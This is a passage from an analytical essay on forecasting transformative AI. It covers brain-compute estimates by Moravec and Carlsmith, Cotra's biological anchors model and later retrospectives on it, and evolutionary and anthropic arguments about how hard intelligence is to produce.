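Engineers are more likely to pass nature's level in a jump than the rarity of jumps suggests, because one jump can bring as much progress as decades of steady work. This is true even though nothing makes engineers speed up just as they reach that level, since few of them are aiming at it. The chance that a level picked at random falls inside a jump equals the share of all progress that came in jumps. Solar cell efficiency rose from about 1 per cent with selenium cells in the 1880s to 28.3 per cent with the best silicon cell today, or 1.45 orders of magnitude. The switch to silicon in 1954 raised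 it from about 1 to 6 per cent, or 0.78 orders of magnitude, more than half the total. If nature's level had been equally likely to lie anywhere in that range on the logarithmic scale, engineers would have had a better than even chance of passing it in that one step, which took only a few years out of about 140.

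## Forecasts of AI from the computing power of the brain

Some forecasters estimate how much computation the brain performs, work out when machines will be able to perform as much, and expect AI to rival people at about that time. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried this in 1988 and Ajeya Cotra did it far more thoroughly in 2020, so the method can now be judged by its record.

### Moravec's forecast

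Moravec began with the retina, because engineers already had programs that did similar work. He reckoned that it looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 calculations for each:

10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec scaled up from the retina by a factor in between, 10,000, to estimate 10¹³ calculations per second for the whole brain. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that rate before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

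His hardware forecast was right, if a little cautious. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹³ FLOP/s in the early 2000s, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 did so around 2017. But no machine in 2010 could do what a brain does.

How much this counts against Moravec depends on what he predicted. He gave 2010 as a date for hardware, although Eliezer Yudkowsky treats it as Moravec's date for AI. Moravec separately expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038.

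*Bio Anchors*, a repost of Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on the subject, reports Yudkowsky's view that Moravec erred by ignoring training. A fast computer still needs a program, and developers now produce one by training, which takes far more computation than running the program for a second or a day. At the rate Moravec estimated, a brain performs about 10²² calculations in its first 32 years. In 2019, training AlphaStar, which could only play StarCraft, took ten times as many.

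### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a new estimate of the brain's computing rate. Its *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* explains that, unlike the estimate in Moravec's forecast, this one is only the first step towards a date. It bears on the computation needed to run a system, which is related to the computation needed to train it.

Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. His main estimate counts the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells:

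synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying the three ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The third factor is the hardest to defend. In the simplest case, a signal changes the voltage of the next cell by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with a single addition. The allowance of 100 covers synapses whose effect varies over time. If chemical processes inside the cells also do much of the brain's computing, even 100 may be too few. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent.

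Moravec's figure is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, which still spanned a factor of 10,000 after three more decades of neuroscience. Neither estimate covers how hard it is to find the software.

### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses Carlsmith's analysis to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. In an interview for AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra describes TAI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster.

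With her tenfold adjustment for engineered designs, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain becomes 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a system takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. For a program that reads, this is the time it takes to read three or four words.

Cotra next estimated the size of the network, measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Typical networks in 2020 used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and she expected a transformative one to run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses.

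Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated that the number grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Examples also differ in length. A system learning to predict the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while one learning to run a business might wait months. She calls the amount of experience behind each useful piece of feedback the effective horizon length. Training compute C is then:

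C = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is FLOP per subjective second, H the horizon in subjective seconds, P the number of parameters and K a constant fitted to existing systems. The last two terms together give the number of examples. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, her figures imply about 10¹⁴ examples:

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible, so she split this approach into three anchors and added three others.

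| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
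| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | – | 10% |

Some summaries of the report differ from it. Epoch AI's, for example, gives the short horizon 15 per cent and the long horizon 20 per cent.

A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand for the lifetime anchor, partly because machines learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had read about as much as a person could in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. She then ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and discounted values up to 10²⁷, because companies could already have afforded such training runs and would have profited enormously if they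 had worked. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that engineers could find something as compact as the 750 million bytes of human DNA and train that instead of a full-sized network. Cotra doubted this. She assumed that a network at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain could learn new video games as well as a person does. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if the anchor were right, such a network should have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried to build fast learners of this kind, but none had matched a person.

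Her weights are judgements, as she acknowledges. The three anchors that require the least computation have a combined weight of 35 per cent, so the median of the overall distribution falls roughly at the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### From computation to a date

GPT-3's training had used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude less. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years until it had fallen by three orders of magnitude. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the richest country.

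She assumes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each trend continued at its full rate until it reached its limit, the largest affordable run would meet the medium-horizon requirement in about 2043. The full model gives a later date because it spreads its probability over all the anchors and treats the last row of the table as no transformative AI this century. Epoch AI reports the model's results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100.

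The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of anchor. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, every anchor except evolution reaches a 50 per cent probability by 2060, while the evolution anchor on its own reaches it around 2090.

### Computing power and electric power

In a long dialogue published in late 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the whole method was unsound. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy very differently. He held that they use computation just as differently, so the brain's FLOP/s are no better a guide than its watts. He also expected new methods to make calculations based on the old ones irrelevant. If the current approach would produce AI only in the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find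 a better one first.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He used her model to put bounds on the date. On his blog, Cold Takes, he made two points that depend on few of her detailed assumptions. AI models would be comparable in size to a human brain for the first time within about a decade, and even her most extreme requirements would probably become affordable within the century.

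Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written on AI forecasting, defended the focus on computing power. The computing power applied to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought a forecast should track the input that had changed most. He also thought Moravec's approach looked rather good in hindsight. Moravec had been too early, but a boom driven by computing power had started when machines were roughly in the range he had identified.

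The comparison with watts counts against anyone who thinks that matching the brain's rate of computation is enough, and the machines of 2010 showed that it is not. The comparison is less damaging to Cotra, because giving AI systems more computation has reliably improved them, while extra watts help only if they power extra computation. Her anchors also span thirteen orders of magnitude, so she already concedes much of Yudkowsky's point. But Shulman's argument supports tracking computation while providing little evidence about how much is enough. Someone could accept all of it and still replace the brain with any other guess in the same range.

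Karnofsky's version is easier to defend than a forecast of 2052, though it relies more on the highest anchor, the computation performed over the course of evolution. If that much computation would be enough to produce a mind, then people will probably produce one in the century when it becomes affordable. This depends on evolution's success not having been a fluke.

### Which inputs held up

In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the inputs to Cotra's model with later measurements. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review, which checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to that model against Epoch AI's data. The models had forecast that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

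The forecasts of spending and the price of computing held up well. Cotra more or less foresaw giant data centres when the largest training runs still cost a few million dollars. Her starting price for computing was less accurate than the trend she predicted. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* extrapolates Epoch AI's data to about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, fifteen times her figure. The paper's figure seems to be for chips running at full speed, which they do not do in training, so her true error was probably smaller. She and Davidson also did not account for training runs getting longer, which let developers get more computation from the same chips.

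The models underestimated growth mainly because they underestimated progress in algorithms. By Alexander's figures, algorithms became 30 per cent more efficient each year in the models, but in reality their efficiency tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the underestimate.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 newer designs could match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not measure and optimise for it directly, as they could for a simple test. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

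Her caution explains only part of the error, because halving every 16 months is a gain of 68 per cent a year, still far below the gains that followed. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, since matching an old network is easy and algorithms for easy tasks have less room to improve than those at the frontier. Later estimates for language models agree fairly well with one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

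If these estimates apply to transformative AI, they also contradict another of Cotra's assumptions. A threefold gain each year for six years comes to 2.9 orders of magnitude. For the medium-horizon anchor, she had allowed three orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2100, so nearly all the progress she expected this century would already have happened.

Marius Hobbhahn identified part of the problem in 2022. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reran Cotra's model with inputs he found more plausible, including faster algorithmic progress, and concluded that transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. He also objected that Cotra had entered the rate of algorithmic progress and the price trend as single numbers, which made her results look more certain than they were. Her model gave transformative AI less than a 10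 per cent chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Whether the biology helped

With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030, which is close to current opinion, so Alexander concludes that the structure was sound and one bad input made the date wrong. He adds that the strangest anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest cancel out, so using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result.

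His critics take the same fact as evidence against the method. Averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, as when several people guess the weight of an ox, but not when some of the estimates have no connection with the answer. The evolution anchor consists largely of computation in the nervous systems of tiny worms, and the critics see no reason why that should affect how much computation it takes to train an AI. They think the errors in the anchors cancelled out by luck, and that Yudkowsky, who had expected AI well before 2050 without such a model, forecast better.

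The two sides also disagree about whether the new methods Yudkowsky expected have arrived. Since 2024 developers have improved AI systems partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Outside estimates put GPT-5's training compute at only a few times GPT-4's, whereas earlier generations had each used around a hundred times as much as the one before. Critics see the shift towards longer computation as the kind of change that a model based on training compute would not account for. Alexander considers it too small to count as a new paradigm, and others add that letting a system compute for long soon costs more than hiring a person.

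Neither side can yet show that the anchors were right or wrong. Measurements since 2020 test the model's forecasts of how fast computation would grow, which don't depend on the brain. Testing the biological part would require knowing how much computation transformative AI takes, and nobody will know that until someone builds it. The growth forecasts have been fairly accurate, except for algorithms, and forecasters can use them without the biological part. Kokotajlo reportedly did so when he kept Cotra's framework but used his own estimate of the computation required.

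Alexander does claim that one anchor, the short-horizon one, has been tested and ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, minutes or even hours, yet haven't transformed the world. But this confuses two kinds of horizon. Alexander classifies tasks by how long they take a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a system needs during training before it gets useful feedback. A system trained mostly to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but it may still learn to do an hour's work. Cotra listed this possibility as a reason to take short horizons seriously, so the success of language models on long tasks is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

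### What an error costs in years

If effective compute grows by a factor r each year, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by:

1 / log₁₀(r) years

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing rate has a larger effect, because the rate enters the formula twice. If the rate is ten times higher, the network uses ten times as many FLOP per second and is also ten times as large, so it needs 10^0.8 times as many examples. This raises training compute by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain therefore becomes about seven for training.

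| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years per order of magnitude | Years for a tenfold error in the brain's rate | Years across Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured since 2020 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Expected by the models, as Alexander reports | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 13 |
| Cotra's settings after 2025 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 17 |
| Cotra's settings once spending and algorithms reach their limits | 1.4 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 54 |

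The third row combines her trends in spending, prices and algorithms for the medium-horizon anchor. The last row shows the slower progress when only prices are still improving and GDP is still growing. In her model this period begins in the early 2040s, well before the median date of 2052. An extra order of magnitude of required computation would then have delayed the forecast by more than seven years, so 2052 was much more sensitive to the choice of anchor than a date in the 2030s would have been.

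At the measured rate of growth, the biology affects the forecast far less. The tenfold adjustment for engineered designs shifts it by less than two years, and even knowing nothing about the brain beyond Carlsmith's range would add only seven years of uncertainty. The error in growth, however, had large effects quickly, as effective compute grew as much in the six years after 2020 as the models had projected for eleven.

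### The anchors and current forecasts

By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute has been measured growing 3.6-fold a year, which happens to equal the models' forecast for effective compute. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Comparing this figure with Cotra's anchors requires multiplying it by about 700, to account for better algorithms since 2020. The result is roughly 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, though it could easily be off by a factor of ten.

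That is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the economy is not growing ten times faster. This supports Cotra's decision to give the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, but does not refute it, since a median is only the middle of a distribution. The table shows when effective compute would reach the other medians if it grew steadily from 10³⁰.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude still to go | Date at the measured rate | Date at Cotra's post-2025 rate |
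|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Genome | 3.5 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Medium horizon | 4.5 | 2031 | 2037 |
| Long horizon | 8 | 2035 | 2046 |
| Evolution | 11 | 2037 | 2053 |

Growth at the measured rate cannot last through the later rows, because a training run that cost $1 billion and doubled in price every year would cost about $1 trillion after ten years. The early rows are more believable, and they agree with the faster current forecasts. Hobbhahn later moved his median for artificial general intelligence to 2030 or earlier, and by 2022 Cotra had moved hers to 2040.

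Many current forecasts do not use the brain as a reference point. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, extrapolates from tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the group estimated that this length doubles about every four months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length a system must manage, with 80 per cent reliability, to automate coding, from three years of human work to one. He made this threefold change after a single new model, which suggests that forecasters who replace biological anchors with performance tests still have to guess what level of performance is enough.

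Alexander says that current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that only people who expect today's methods to fail give later dates. Surveys suggest that later dates have had wider support. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question was about machines being able to fully automate every occupation. Many of the researchers may have changed their minds since, but the 69-year gap between these dates for nearly the same event is larger than almost any disagreement over the anchors.

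Cotra's framework can also produce a slow forecast without assuming that today's methods fail. If spending grew no faster than GDP from now on and algorithms stopped improving, effective compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. The medium-horizon anchor, 4.5 orders of magnitude away, could then not be reached until about 2060.

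## What the evolution of intelligence says about its difficulty

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so many people infer that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it. This version also needs a premise about how good engineers are, which evolution's success cannot support. Anyone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the evolutionary argument. In the second version, engineers could repeat evolution's search on a computer, so the effort required is at most the effort of doing so.

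Evolutionary history gives evidence about the resources evolution used to produce intelligence, how long it took and how often it succeeded. But all of this evidence comes from a planet where intelligence did evolve, which may make intelligence look easier to produce than it is.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra's evolution anchor, the highest of her six, starts from the first neurons, which appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed an average population of 10²¹ animals, each with about the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP/s:

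10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the people alive today would add nearly as much computation per second as the worms, but people have existed for only a tiny fraction of that time.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, find such numbers hard to take seriously. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the equivalent of two seconds of this worldwide activity, and GPT-4 can plainly do more than two seconds of worm evolution could achieve. This would be a good objection to a prediction, but 10⁴¹ is an upper bound and implies nothing about how much engineers can do with less.

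Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation eight years before Cotra. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s and a very detailed one around 10¹⁰, while a model that lumps neurons together might need only 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

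The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one should be 10³⁴. The total over the year would then be between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, so Cotra's figure is slightly below the range. With the simple neuron model, the total is 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's. Her figure is lower because a nematode has only around 300 neurons, which gives her population about a thirtieth as many neurons as theirs. Each neuron also takes about a thirtieth as much compute to simulate, and she counts a third as much time.

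The correction also matters for their conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. They assumed growth of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or 15 orders in a century. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so a century of growth would just about reach 10³¹ FLOP/s, but not 10³⁴.

### Simulating more than neurons

All of these figures leave out the environment the animals lived in. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neurons have no special status in evolution. DNA is what changes between generations, and whether an animal passes its DNA on depends on its gut, its parasites and the weather as well as its brain. The essay therefore assumes one calculation per second for every relevant atom. Its inputs are 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, and 10¹⁶ seconds. Their product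 is 10⁶⁰ FLOP, although the essay gives 10⁷⁰. Even 10⁶⁰ is far too low for a real molecular simulation, which has to recalculate each atom's position about 10¹⁵ times per simulated second.

Someone trying to evolve an intelligent program would have no reason to simulate digestion. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment would probably look quite unlike nature, with tasks chosen to reward reasoning. For example, Tiwary and colleagues' virtual animals evolved useful eyes in simple mazes.

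How much computation a simpler world would need depends on how many animals can share it. Ahuja and Schmidt worked through two examples from the forecaster Nuño Sempere. Running the video game Minecraft for 10¹⁶ seconds takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and simulating the atmosphere for as long takes 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible beside 10⁴¹ FLOP. But the Minecraft figure is for a single copy of the game, and if each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

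Simulating a shared world could take much less computation. Using as much computation for the environment as for the neurons would only double the bound, and it would allow 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is ample for open desert, but an average square metre would also have to include two million worms.

Ege Erdil, a forecaster, suggested avoiding these choices by starting from energy. In physics, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, which limits how much information anything on it can process. Erdil reduced this limit greatly, mainly because living things use far more energy than the minimum and most sunlight never reaches them, and arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

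Ahuja and Schmidt kept the sunlight but replaced Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human body, on the assumption that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average. They recommend an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. Their description does not lead to that number, though. A body that uses 100 watts and computes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. A billion years of sunlight comes to 4 × 10³³ joules, which gives:

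4 × 10³³ × 10¹³ = 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP

This is about two million times their bound, so they must have made further deductions that they do not explain. One deduction is easy to justify, because photosynthesis captures only about a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and animals live on what it captures. That lowers the ceiling to 4 × 10⁴³, which is still 400 times Cotra's estimate.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
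|---|---|
| Animal neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Animal neurons (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Neurons and one shared atmosphere | 10⁴¹ |
| Neurons and a game world for each animal | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Sunlight, with Erdil's deductions | 10⁴⁵ |
| Sunlight, as Ahuja and Schmidt published it | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Sunlight captured by plants, at human efficiency | 4 × 10⁴³ |
| Every atom, at one calculation a second | 10⁶⁰ |

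There are also strong reasons to expect that engineers would need much less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. A cleverer animal may lose out because its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they cannot tell whether the reduction is 5, 10 or 25 orders. The bound is therefore too loose to predict when artificial intelligence will be developed. It might still show that a feasible amount of computation would be enough, but only if a second run of evolution would also produce intelligence.

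### Evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked the difficulty of problems by how long evolution took to solve them. In his 1990 essay "Elephants Don't Play Chess", he noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them. Moravec had argued much the same in 1988, writing that the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement contain a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. This argument was a good explanation of why computers of the 1980s could play draughts well but could not cross a cluttered room.

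If evolutionary age measures difficulty, machines should master the newest abilities first. The table gives rough dates for six of them.

| Ability | Approximate age | Machines matched the best or trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,500 years | 1997 |
| Sorting photographs by what they show | Over 500 million years, for object vision | 2015 |
| Go | At least 2,500 years | 2016 |
| Writing fluent prose | 100,000 years or more, for language | Early 2020s |
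| School olympiad mathematics | A few thousand years | 2025 |
| Running a half-marathon | About 2 million years, for human distance running | 2026 |

Chess and running fit the prediction that older abilities are harder for machines, but object recognition does not. It is far older than language, yet machines managed it first. In 2015, programs could sort pictures as well as a trained person, but none could write a coherent page of text. The pattern still holds loosely for manual work. AI systems solved olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, but in 2026 household robots were still less dependable than people at ordinary chores.

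The order seems to depend largely on what data engineers had. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, and there is no comparable record of the signals people's nerves send to their muscles. These models are also evidence against Brooks's stronger claim, that reasoning is easy once a creature can act in the world, because they learned to reason before they could act in it.

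The timetable is also a poor measure of difficulty because it includes work that an engineer with a computer and a power supply doesn't have to repeat. About 3 billion of Brooks's 3.5 billion years had passed before there were any vertebrates, and life was single-celled for most of that time. Even after neurons appeared, the time a trait took to evolve depended on the population's size and breeding rate, and on whether the trait was useful at the time.

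### Clever animals on separate branches

Evidence from separate lineages avoids some of these problems. In convergent evolution, similar traits evolve independently in different lineages, as eyes did. If complex thinking had evolved many times, it could hardly depend on a single, extremely improbable event.

Shulman and Bostrom's main examples are octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless use tools, form memories and communicate by sight. The lineages of people and crows separated about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows deceive rivals to protect their hidden food. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours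 about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

Behaviour alone can't show whether bird and mammal brains also evolved separately, because both groups might have inherited the same circuits from an ancestor that made little use of them. In February 2025 *Science* published three studies of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the neocortex in mammals. One group, led by Fernando García-Moreno in Bilbao, tracked when and where nerve cells form in chicks, geckos and mice. It found that circuits with similar sensory functions in birds and mammals form at different times and in different parts of the embryo, which suggests that they evolved independently.

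The other two studies found more similarities. Cells that dampen activity in other cells had changed little in about 300 million years. Many of the cells that excite others had diverged, but some of these still had similar genetic switches in birds and mammals. Evolution therefore seems to have built complex brains at least twice among vertebrates, but partly from the same inherited parts. Octopuses evolved complex brains more independently, though they also inherited neurons.

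In slides for a talk, Shulman lists three ways to interpret the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once there are nervous systems. Or crow-level intelligence may be easy to evolve, but going further very hard. Or their wormlike common ancestor may, by great luck, have passed on an unusually good kind of nervous system to build on. We cannot tell from these animals alone which is right, because none of them reached the human level and all of them share that ancestor.

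Crows use tools flexibly, which makes it very hard to believe that this ability required a rare accident in the primate lineage. But as Shulman and Bostrom put it, a crow's brain might be like a chess program, good at what it does without being a step towards anything more general.

The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is only limited evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. People have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche another toolmaker would need. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, such as the Neanderthals, before only *Homo sapiens* remained. If the first such species usually prevents a second, it will be alone however easy the last stage of its evolution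 was.

### Observers see only the successes

The main objection to all three inferences is that nobody could have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence as great as ours with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

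Whether human existence favors either of the two possibilities depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

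Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God creates. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because on either outcome everyone in the group has the same evidence as you. If you then find that you are in room 7, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails.

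Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in room 7 then brings the odds back to even.

| | Heads : tails before seeing the room | Heads : tails after seeing room 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 : 1 | 100 : 1 |
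| Self-sampling and self-indication | 1 : 100 | 1 : 1 |

The two assumptions give very different odds that intelligence is common. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely at first, self-indication makes the one where intelligence is common 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, because it contains that many times more planets with observers like us. No biological evidence could outweigh this. Self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, leaves the odds unchanged, because in both cases every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved.

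Self-indication therefore supports the argument for AI, but it also implies that if there is any chance at all that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does. Someone who finds that absurd will hesitate to accept the same reasoning about evolution. The assumption also does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared early and spread through the galaxy, few observers would find themselves on an old planet with no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

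Under self-sampling, biological evidence matters again, but mainly from traits that humans didn't need. Traits that led to humans had to appear on any planet with people like us, so their appearance here shows little about how easily they evolve. Suppose echolocation is equally likely to evolve on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours. Its evolution here, in bats and dolphins, makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is also evidence, because our existence didn't depend on it. But the neurons and genes they share with us come from a common ancestor, so these animals can't show whether those shared features evolved by luck.

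Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and that the self-sampling assumption supports it moderately at best. That seems fair, though the moderate support applies mainly to the evolution from the first nervous systems to animals like crows.

### The timing of unlikely steps

The dates of events on Earth also provide evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used them to argue that intelligence is very rare. He supposed that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, each so unlikely that it would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. On nearly all planets the sequence would never finish, so the useful question is when the steps happen on the few planets where it does.

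Suppose n steps must occur in order within a habitable period of length T. Step i has a constant chance λᵢ per year, and λᵢT is far below 1. The chance that the step occurs in a particular short interval dt is then about λᵢ × dt, whether the interval comes early or late. The chance of completing all the steps at a particular set of times is about:

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × dtⁿ

This doesn't depend on the times, so every possible schedule is equally likely. On successful planets, the steps fall like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T and then numbered from left to right. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, counting the one before the first step and the one after the last. Nothing distinguishes one gap from another, so they all have the same average length:

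T / (n + 1)

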